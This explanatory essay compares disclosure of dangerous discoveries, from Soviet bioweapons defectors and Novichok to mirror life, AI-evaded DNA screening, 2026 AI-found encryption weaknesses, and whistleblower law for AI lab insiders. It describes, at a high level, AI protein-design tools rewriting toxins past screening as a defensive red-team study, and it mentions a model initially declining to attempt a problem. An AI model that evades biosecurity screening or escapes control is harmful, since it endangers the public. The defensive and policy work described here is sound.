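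The secrecy had kept a mistake from being corrected. Pell could also be wrong about Wexcombe's model. If she warns the public that the capability exists but nobody outside the lab can repeat her test, a false alarm could last for years. An outside evaluator with the full details could catch the error.

### Defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme

Vladimir Pasechnik ran an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that secretly developed biological weapons. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In October 1989, on a business trip to France, Pasechnik contacted the British embassy, and British officials took him to London. He described a programme far larger than Western analysts had thought.

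Britain shared Pasechnik's account with the United States, and the two governments kept it from the public. In May 1990 their ambassadors raised the matter privately in Moscow, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four of the sites. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had helped hide the evidence from the visitors. That December he toured American sites in return and found only abandoned facilities, although his superiors had always told him that the United States had its own secret programme. He left for America in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

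In the same year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russia also agreed to visits by British and American experts to its laboratories, but it never let them into the military ones.

Telling governments privately had clear advantages. The two men could describe methods, names and places in as much detail as their questioners wanted, so analysts could compare their accounts and choose which buildings to ask to see. Little of that detail reached terrorists or other states. But privacy also let Britain and the United States decide how hard to press the Soviet Union, and in 1990 they did not want to embarrass its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms they supported. Officials in Moscow knew that Pasechnik had gone, so they had more than a year to prepare for the inspectors.

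Alibek told his story on American television in 1998 and in his 1999 book *Biohazard*. By then the governments had known the main facts for years, and specialists doubted some of his more dramatic claims. The public account mainly helped voters and legislators understand a danger that officials had handled without them.

Even condemning a weapon can draw attention to it. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, an agreement against using chemical and biological weapons. Japan took it as a sign that Western powers thought biological weapons would work, and went on to develop and use them.

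### Mirzayanov and the Novichok agents

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons, where he checked whether foreign spies could detect its work from traces in the air and water. In September 1992, as governments were finishing a treaty to ban chemical weapons, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia had secretly developed a new and more powerful class of nerve agent, later known as Novichok. The article gave no chemical structures.

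Mirzayanov objected that Russia was about to sign the treaty while keeping weapons that were not on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. He had also found dangerous traces of chemicals outside the plants and thought that people living nearby had a right to know. The security service arrested him in October 1992 for revealing state secrets. A closed trial began in January 1994, and the authorities dropped the case that March after protests in Russia and abroad.

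His warning did not get the agents onto the treaty's lists. The treaty bans any toxic chemical made as a weapon, listed or not, but inspectors watch the listed ones most closely. Western governments preferred to study the agents quietly. *Die Zeit* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in 2018 that German intelligence had obtained a sample from a Russian scientist in the 1990s and shared what it learned with several allies, some of which made tiny amounts of the agent to test their protective equipment.

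Mirzayanov, by then living in the United States, published the structures in his 2008 book, *State Secrets*. He argued that inspectors couldn't control chemicals missing from the lists, and that only a well-equipped laboratory could make them safely. Critics thought he had given other states and terrorists a starting point. The US government evidently disliked the attention. In leaked cables from 2009, it told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book. In 2013, scientific advisers to the organisation that enforces the treaty still said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

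In March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. A woman who later came into contact with the poison died. Britain blamed Russia, and Russian officials replied that any country could have made the agent because the formula was in Mirzayanov's book. So publishing a method can also help an attacker who already has it, by increasing the number of possible suspects.

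There is no public evidence that any attacker learned to make the agent from the book. A Russian banker had died from a poison of this type in 1995, thirteen years before the book came out. The published structures helped some defenders. In 2016, Iranian chemists made small amounts of several such agents and published data that laboratories can use to identify them.

The treaty's members added the agents to its lists in November 2019, 27 years after the newspaper article and 11 years after the book, but only 20 months after the Salisbury attack. Mirzayanov was right that the lists had a gap, though the attack probably did much more than his book to get governments to close it. Governments could have acted on the 1992 warning without anyone publishing the agents' chemical structures, since some already had the details.

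### A warning about organisms nobody can build

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, and no one has ever made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought the ability to build one was probably at least ten years away.

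The group spent a long time trying to prove itself wrong before it said anything in public. Most members were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. At an event described in Stanford Health Policy's *Health Policy Forum*, group member David Relman said that it took him two years to come to grips with the danger. He said the scientists had hoped to find a fatal flaw in their reasoning but could not. James Smith, who helped coordinate the work, told 80,000 Hours that leading immunologists and ecologists had looked specifically for such a flaw.

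The scientists then had to decide whether to publish. They recognised that a warning would create an attention hazard by drawing attention to a destructive idea. But they expected well-meaning researchers to build mirror bacteria eventually if nobody objected. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation had already given nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to create mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

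They also thought a warning would give attackers little help in the near term. Building a mirror bacterium would take many skilled people, specialist suppliers and years of work. Smith cited cost estimates of $500 million to $1 billion. A reckless group would probably need help from scientists and funders who didn't understand the danger, and a public warning would make that help harder to get. Relman said disclosure was safe for now because nobody could respond by building the organism the following week.

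The response was quick by the standards of science policy. After a meeting in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless new research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. In July 2025 a UNESCO committee called for a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. A year later the US government listed creating mirror organisms among the experiments that federal money may not support. That rule doesn't bind private funders or other countries, and it doesn't restrict most purely computational research.

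Two members of the original group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. That is encouraging, but they had helped give the warning themselves and could not know about secret projects. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expected that some scientists might still try to create them. They thought secrecy would not work because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and they feared that secrecy would make countries suspicious of each other.

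Scientists disagree much more about the steps that lead towards a mirror bacterium. Smith said that researchers in the United States and China want to make one important component because it might help them manufacture drugs. The component could not reproduce or spread by itself, but making it might bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell, and nobody knows how much closer. At a National Academies workshop, some speakers said that natural barriers might prevent a self-replicating mirror organism and that it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

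Mirror life does not exist yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it could be 10 to 30 years away, so no one will know for a long time whether the warning about it prevented a disaster or gave someone the idea of causing one. The warning has already persuaded the people most likely to build mirror life to stop, partly because some of them gave the warning themselves.

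### Repairing DNA screening before publication

Companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests against lists of dangerous genes. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a choke point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical object. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft began testing whether AI protein-design tools could get around the screening. Such a tool can rewrite a known toxin so that the screening software does not recognize its sequence but the protein might still work.

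Researchers used open-source AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them past four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands got through. The systems' performance varied widely, and the weakest missed most of the variants. The researchers never made any of the proteins. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* similarly advises anyone who finds a gap in screening to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard.

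The researchers told the people who could fix the problem before they told the public. *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they worked with four DNA companies to test the software and develop patches. GlobalSpec reported that, after the updates, the systems caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to be dangerous. The other 3 per cent still got through, though no one knows how many of those proteins would work.

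*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Anyone can read the paper, but the team gave its hazardous data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva. Researchers who want this material must prove their identity and explain what they plan to do. If the organisation approves, they sign an agreement that limits how they use it. The most sensitive files have the strictest conditions. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the service running.

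This was managed access, similar to what the American advisory board had wanted for the bird flu papers in 2011. This time an independent organisation was willing to do the vetting and a company was willing to pay for it. Managing access was also easier because only a few screening firms needed the details urgently, and they had them before publication, whereas health officials in dozens of countries might have needed the flu data.

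Managed access still has weak points. An approved reader could leak the files, and a skilled attacker could repeat much of the work with the same open-source tools. The updates protect the public only if DNA companies install them, and some companies don't screen orders at all. But the software makers had closed most of the gap before attackers could learn about it from the paper.

### Comparing the cases

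The table gives rough judgements. Lead time means how long defenders had before an attacker could use the danger.

| Case | What was disclosed | Who heard it | Lead time | Was there a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Existence, then method | Everyone | Short for a skilled laboratory | Partial: monitoring and vaccines |
| Pasechnik and Alibek, 1989–92 | Existence and method | Two governments at first | None, as the programme was running | Pressure on Moscow |
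| Mirzayanov, 1992 | Existence | Everyone | None, as Russia had the agents | Adding them to the treaty's lists |
| Mirzayanov, 2008 | Chemical structures | Everyone | Short for a state laboratory | Adding them to the treaty's lists |
| Mirror life, 2024 | The danger and the broad approach | Everyone, after private study | At least ten years | Not building it |
| Protein screening, 2025 | Existence to all, method to vetted people | Screening firms first | About two years of private work | A software update |

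Public warning worked best for mirror life because scientists and funders all over the world had to stop, and nobody could have contacted them all in confidence. A handful of firms could fix the screening software, so the Microsoft team lost little by telling them first. In the Soviet cases, the government that could end the programme was also hiding it, and neither private pressure nor a newspaper article was enough to make it open everything.

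Pell's situation is closest to the screening case, because equipment makers can repair the weakness and need details that the public doesn't. But she has much less time than the mirror-life scientists had, because Wexcombe's model already works and rivals may be only months behind. Relman's argument that nobody could act on the news soon would not apply to her.

We can't tell from these cases how much each factor matters by itself. The mirror-life warning had a long lead time, a simple fix and unusually credible messengers, and any of them might explain the response. The lack of known attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The mousepox paper, the two bird flu papers and Mirzayanov's book all contained methods or structures. If each of these four works had carried a 20 per cent chance of leading to an attack, there would still be a 41 per cent chance of seeing none. A 20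 per cent risk would be far too high for a virus like smallpox.

The sample is also skewed towards disputes that became public. Historians may never hear about an insider's confidential warning to a government, whether the government quietly removed the danger or did nothing.

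## What happened when AI labs found weaknesses in internet encryption in 2026?

In 2026 AI labs found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages, payments and software updates secure. Almost every organisation in the world relies on cryptography, whereas the researchers who tested DNA screening had only a few firms to warn. The labs published some findings in full and reported others only to the US government.

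### The attacks that Anthropic published

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found two new cryptographic attacks. The first, described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), is on HAWK, a method of making digital signatures. These signatures let a computer check who sent a message. NIST, the US standards institute, was considering adopting HAWK because it wanted signatures that would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signatures in use today.

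Experts had examined HAWK for two years when Claude found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack.

The second attack is on a weakened form of AES, a standard that encrypts much of the world's data. The version Anthropic studied normally scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only when there are seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but the victim would still have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice.

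Anthropic could publish both methods because neither affected any system in use. HAWK's designers could still change it, and NIST could still reject it. Anthropic told the designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and to companies. It then released both papers, working code for the HAWK attack, and a record of Claude's reasoning on AES.

The greater hazard was what rivals could learn about the model. Anthropic's researchers weren't experts in cryptography, yet they had obtained a new attack on a respected design for the price of a sports car. At first Claude made no serious attempt on AES, on the grounds that no improvement was possible. It made progress only after a researcher told it that models give up on such problems too easily. Disclosing this gave any rival whose own model had given the same answer a reason to try again.

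Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems. It thought academia, government and industry should work out the answer together.

### From private reports to public statements

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the government since the summer. They said their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They told both the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government.

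VandeHei wrote that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. In July, Anthropic had called the HAWK and AES attacks the strongest it had found so far. The earliest private reports may therefore have been about the speed of progress rather than a finished discovery.

The government asked the labs to pause this work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that all three did. One source said Anthropic had held off since October, and both said Google had almost stopped its cryptography research in November. No public account gives a date for OpenAI's pause. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied.

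News of the secret findings began to leak in November. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists the clues, which included vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers that they had seen the findings. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that the labs were holding cryptographic "bombshells". Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported his remark alongside a different rumour, that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. If the answer were yes, and somebody found a fast enough method, most encryption would fail. Outsiders could not tell which rumour was right.

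On 30 November, after showing the work to outside cryptographers and the government, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported Anthropic's view that the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in some lattices.

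The same evening, a leak revealed that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* repeated his warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Chen also wanted staff to discuss any such work only with people who needed to know, and that OpenAI declined to comment.

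Rivals could infer from the leaked instruction that OpenAI thought its models might find a weakness, even though the instruction didn't describe one. Georgy Flerov similarly inferred an American bomb project from the absence of published papers on fission.

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA publicly told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computers together posed a "significant threat". In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Neither notice identified the companies or the affected algorithms. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum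 Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster move.

On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later the two labs confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The labs withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was planning new rules.

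| Date | Who revealed it | Existence | Affected area | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic, to everyone | Yes | HAWK and weakened AES | In full |
| From the summer | Three labs, to two agencies | Fast progress, and later weaknesses | Not public | Not public |
| November | Insiders and their contacts, to everyone | Hints | Cryptography in general | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic, to everyone | Yes, in theory | Lattices | Published |
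| 30 November | Probably an insider, through The Information | Only OpenAI's fear of a breakthrough | Cryptography in general | No |
| 2 December | US agencies, to everyone | Confirmed | Some cryptography in use | No |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, to everyone | Confirmed by the finders | Mathematics that the post-quantum standards don't use | Withheld |
| 6 December | Anonymous sources, through Reuters | Nothing new, only pauses and proposed rules | Nothing new | No |

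Nobody is known to have published the withheld methods. The statements slightly narrowed the search for anyone trying to repeat the discovery by ruling out programming errors and the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had a good reason to rule out the standards. Anthropic had cast some doubt on lattices only five days earlier, and organisations might have delayed moving to the new standards if they thought those were broken.

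A strong rival lab probably learned little from the December statements, because Anthropic had already shown in July that a model could find mathematical flaws in cryptography. But the July attack was on an unused design, so the news that two labs had succeeded against systems in use was better evidence that searching for such flaws could work. That evidence would have mattered most to a government that had doubted whether the search was worth paying for.

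### What changed after the warnings

The makers of power-station equipment would need details from Pell before they could repair it, but most users of encryption didn't need details from the labs. Whichever older algorithm is weak, their remedy is to switch to the post-quantum standards, which NIST had already published. Disclosing that a weakness existed was therefore enough to get some of them to start switching.

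Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the target date for finishing their own moves from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google and the software community Mozilla also sped up after the 2 December announcement, according to Reuters. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. The organisations may not meet these plans. The move was already under way before the warnings. In June President Trump had ordered government agencies to finish by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

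Moving to the new encryption standards earlier protects more messages from spies who record them to decrypt later. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. Suppose an attack becomes practical in 2032. A bank that moves in mid-2027 instead of mid-2031 protects four more years of messages, but it can't protect anything that spies recorded before the move. Patching a power station doesn't leave this problem, because an attacker can't use the old flaw to cause a blackout in the past.

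Some equipment will take longer to fix. The NSA warned that owners of many devices may be unable to update the built-in checks on their software, in which case they would have to replace the hardware.

The warnings also disrupted financial markets. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Reuters linked Bitcoin's fall to the 2 December announcement. But investors had also heard about P versus NP and the lattice papers within a few days, so nobody can say how much of the fall each caused.

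Caputo and colleagues found that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. The two official notices of 2 December seemed to disagree, though both could be right. The NSA was addressing people whose information must stay secret for decades and whose enemies record their traffic. The joint statement was about the public, who mostly need to know whether their bank accounts are safe this month. Neither notice explained this difference. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but thought businesses should still move quickly.

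Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blamed much of the confusion on official silence. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published a single short statement and didn't link to it from its home page. As Soghoian understood it, the people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret, and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Others posted guesses, some of which may have come from private briefings. Soghoian feared that panic would make organisations rush to change their systems without the years of planning and testing that went into preparing computers for the year 2000. A rushed change costs more and can shut down important services.

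In its technical guidance, the NSA told the owners of classified networks to remove several widely used methods that the government does not currently approve for those networks. Readers also searched this list for hints about the weaknesses, although Matishak and Martin pointed out that the guidance doesn't describe any of the methods as broken. Wrong guesses can spread as quickly as right ones, but officials can hardly give defenders useful instructions without creating clues of this kind.

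While the findings stay secret, outsiders can't check how serious they are. A weakness could reduce the computation needed for an attack by a factor of 67 million and still leave the attack impractical, as Anthropic's work on the larger versions of HAWK suggests. Outsiders also can't tell whether another country found the same weaknesses first. A lack of visible attacks would prove little, because a spy agency that can read its enemies' messages keeps quiet about it. With DNA screening, by contrast, the researchers measured how many dangerous sequences got through before and after the repair.

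The public record suggests that the labs and agencies kept the discoveries largely out of public view for a few months, until insiders and their contacts began to hint at them. The method has stayed secret longer. VandeHei reported that the government issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, and he attributed this to the labs' progress and the fear of theft. The leak from OpenAI came two days before the warning, but there is no evidence that it prompted the warning.

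### Should the government control the research?

The NSA's proposals would go well beyond a pause. According to Reuters, the agency is considering whether to require government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. It also wants a first look at any significant code-breaking result from AI, and limits on what commercial users can do with the models. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict the use and export of strong encryption.

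Officials mainly fear theft. VandeHei reported that some in the intelligence agencies worry China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. The labs are responsible for their own security, and a discovery can be stolen only after someone has made it. VandeHei considered the government's approach smart and proactive, although he compared its secret checks on unreleased models to a hidden system of regulation.

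Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and a special case, and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. An elected government has a better claim to make that choice than a company, particularly one that could profit from announcing a breakthrough.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement and added that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported similar objections from large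 companies and independent experts, who said the controls would harm national security.

Much of this disagreement is about how attackers would get the knowledge. Suppose spies have a 30 per cent chance of stealing any weakness a lab finds. If the lab finds one, defenders can cut the share of unprotected systems from 90 to 50 per cent. As before, expected damage is the chance that attackers have the knowledge multiplied by the share of systems that are unprotected.

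| Attackers' chance of finding the weakness themselves | Expected damage if the lab searches | Expected damage if the lab pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% of the worst case | 9% |
| 60% | 36% | 54% |

With these numbers, a pause does more harm than good once the attackers' own chance is above about 27 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, which suggests a third strong lab could too. But they didn't reveal whether they had found the same ones, and both have stronger models than any Chinese lab has released. A pause also does nothing about the weaknesses already found. For those, the labs can only tighten security and get people to move to the new standards.

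One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Anthropic may still have lost less than two-thirds of its lead, because its general models can keep improving during the pause and may do the cryptography faster when work resumes. But in the meantime, Anthropic is finding fewer weaknesses that it could tell defenders about.

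The rules could also drive away people who are good at finding weaknesses in encryption. The labs employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to Americans. Some worry that the government might classify their research and bar them from reading it, which would resemble the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons.

Soghoian raised another problem with giving the NSA a first look. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has a reason to keep a weakness secret and use it. He argued that the US government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wanted people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions. Pell would face the same difficulty if she reported Wexcombe's model to an agency that also attacks foreign power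 stations.

### Earlier secrets in cryptography

Governments have tried to keep cryptographic discoveries to themselves before. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed that in principle they didn't need to. This idea, now called public-key cryptography, lets a shop take a card payment online from someone it has never dealt with.

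Ellis couldn't find a practical way to do it, and neither could his colleagues for the next three years. In 1973 a new recruit, Clifford Cocks, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a second method in 1974, and the agency kept all of this work secret.

American academics soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a system very similar to Cocks's. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's. It didn't acknowledge the work publicly until 1997, when the academic versions were already in use across the internet.

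This history supports Soghoian's view that nobody can keep a monopoly on mathematics. It also shows that knowing a goal is possible may not be enough to reach it. GCHQ's mathematicians had Ellis's proof for three years before one of them found a method. An AI lab could try thousands of approaches in that time, so the gap between hearing of a result and repeating it is probably much shorter now.

Attacks have sometimes stayed secret for longer. By 1974 the IBM team designing DES, then the planned American encryption standard, knew of a powerful general way to attack ciphers. They strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. The secrecy protected users of DES for about sixteen years, but other designers, unaware of the technique, produced ciphers that it could break. If the labs' method stays secret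 for long, people could likewise design new systems that are vulnerable to it.

The NSA also tried to review academic work before publication. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that presenting papers on cryptography might break arms export rules. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for talks with universities. In 1981 a study group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

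Many researchers cooperated, and the NSA seldom objected. Its request for a first look at AI findings resembles this older scheme but would be easier to enforce, because three companies hold most of the relevant models. In the 1980s, any mathematician could make a discovery without special equipment, and many of them lived abroad.

Even cooperation from the author's employer didn't always keep a paper secret. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company agreed. But the paper had already gone to outside reviewers, and one of them gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

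## Can an insider warn only the authorities or an outside evaluator?

A restricted disclosure could let Pell prompt the makers of power-station equipment to start repairs without Tarn or any attackers hearing about it. In the earlier example of a four-month lead, telling only the engineers led to far less expected damage than a public warning did. Like Pasechnik and Alibek, she could also give private recipients far more detail than she could safely publish.

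But Pell doesn't know the engineers, and they have no reason to believe a stranger. She needs someone who can check her claim, find the right people and keep the secret.

### How a private report could reach the people who can act

Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a 2024 proposal, would create such an intermediary in the US government. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for good or for harm. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and adapts a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and the public later. Dangerous capabilities are harder to handle this way because, although a lab can guard its own model, no single company can fix everything the model might attack, such as power stations.

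The process starts with a finder, who may work for the lab, an outside evaluator, a university or a government. The finder reports to a coordinator, a single office that receives all such reports, so the finder doesn't have to guess which of a dozen agencies to call. The designers also expected that people with no trusted place to report would be more likely to go public too early.

The coordinator would then decide how urgent each report is, using a system adapted from the one that the cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software flaws. Staff would judge how easily someone could exploit the danger and how badly it could hurt the public, then choose a response such as "track", "attend" or "act". The coordinator would send serious reports to the lead agency for that kind of danger, such as CISA for cyberattacks. That agency would form a working group of other agencies, companies and outside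 experts to confirm the finding and organise the defence. A threat of hundreds or thousands of deaths would also go to the president's National Security Council.

Nobody has built this system. If it existed, Pell's report might travel like this:

| Date | Step | Who learns something new | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Pell files a report | A few people at the coordinator | The capability and the type of equipment (level 2) |
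| 2 March | The coordinator rates it "act" | A few officials at CISA | The same |
| 5 March | CISA repeats the test at Wexcombe | CISA's testers | The full test procedure (level 4) |
| 12 March | The working group meets | The equipment maker's engineers | The flaws in their own product |
| 20 March | Repairs begin | Power companies | Which equipment to update or disconnect |

Each recipient gets only the information its job requires. Under the proposal, the coordinator would collect the minimum it needs for triage, so a thief who broke into its office would find little about methods. The engineers need to understand the flaws, even though an attacker would want those details too, but they don't need to know how Wexcombe trained the model, which is what Tarn would want.

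The private stage helps only while attackers either don't know the capability is available or can't get a model that has it. It also gives Pell little anonymity, because Wexcombe will realise by 5 March that somebody has reported it, and only a few people could have.

The United States still has no office quite like the coordinator. When its designers were writing, a presidential order required labs to give the Commerce Department some of their test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2026 the labs took their encryption findings to the NSA and a government testing centre without any such process. That July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill to improve the tracking and processing of AI security and safety incidents and risks.

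### What the law protects

Most of the leading American labs are in California, where the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, forbids labs from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the authority to deal with the risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

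A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

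Pell might not meet this standard. The attacks in the earlier example would cause $500 million of damage if repairs started late, which is half the threshold. She would therefore need reason to think that blackouts could kill or badly injure more than 50 people. If a human attacker closely supervised the model, the attack might not count at all.

The protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. As a tester, she probably belongs to this group, though LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found its boundary unclear. Other employees are protected only when they report a breach of the law.

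SB 53 applies to labs that have trained, or begun to train, at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. For those labs, the whistleblower protection also covers smaller models. But the law would not apply to a lab that reached the frontier through better algorithms without using that much compute on any one model.

It may also be legal for Wexcombe's managers to wait. SB 53 gives labs 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a worrying test result doesn't normally count as one. A large lab must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

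The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no whistleblower protection. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Insiders in New York have to rely on the legislature's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, a general law that covers employees, former employees and individual contractors. They may report any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum death toll or financial loss. They must usually give the employer a chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. One exception applies when a supervisor already knows about the danger and won't act, but Wexcombe's managers would argue that running tests for another month counts as acting.

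The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the clause that extends this protection to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. An insider can go directly to the authorities without losing protection, as the Council of the EU (2019) noted. The directive also protects an insider who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or who does so straight away because there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or because reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing.

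The report must still concern a breach, and a dangerous capability isn't one by itself. Pell would have to argue that Wexcombe had failed in a duty such as assessing or reducing the risk, and it is unclear how far those duties apply to a model that a lab uses only internally. The directive also mainly helps people who work in Europe.

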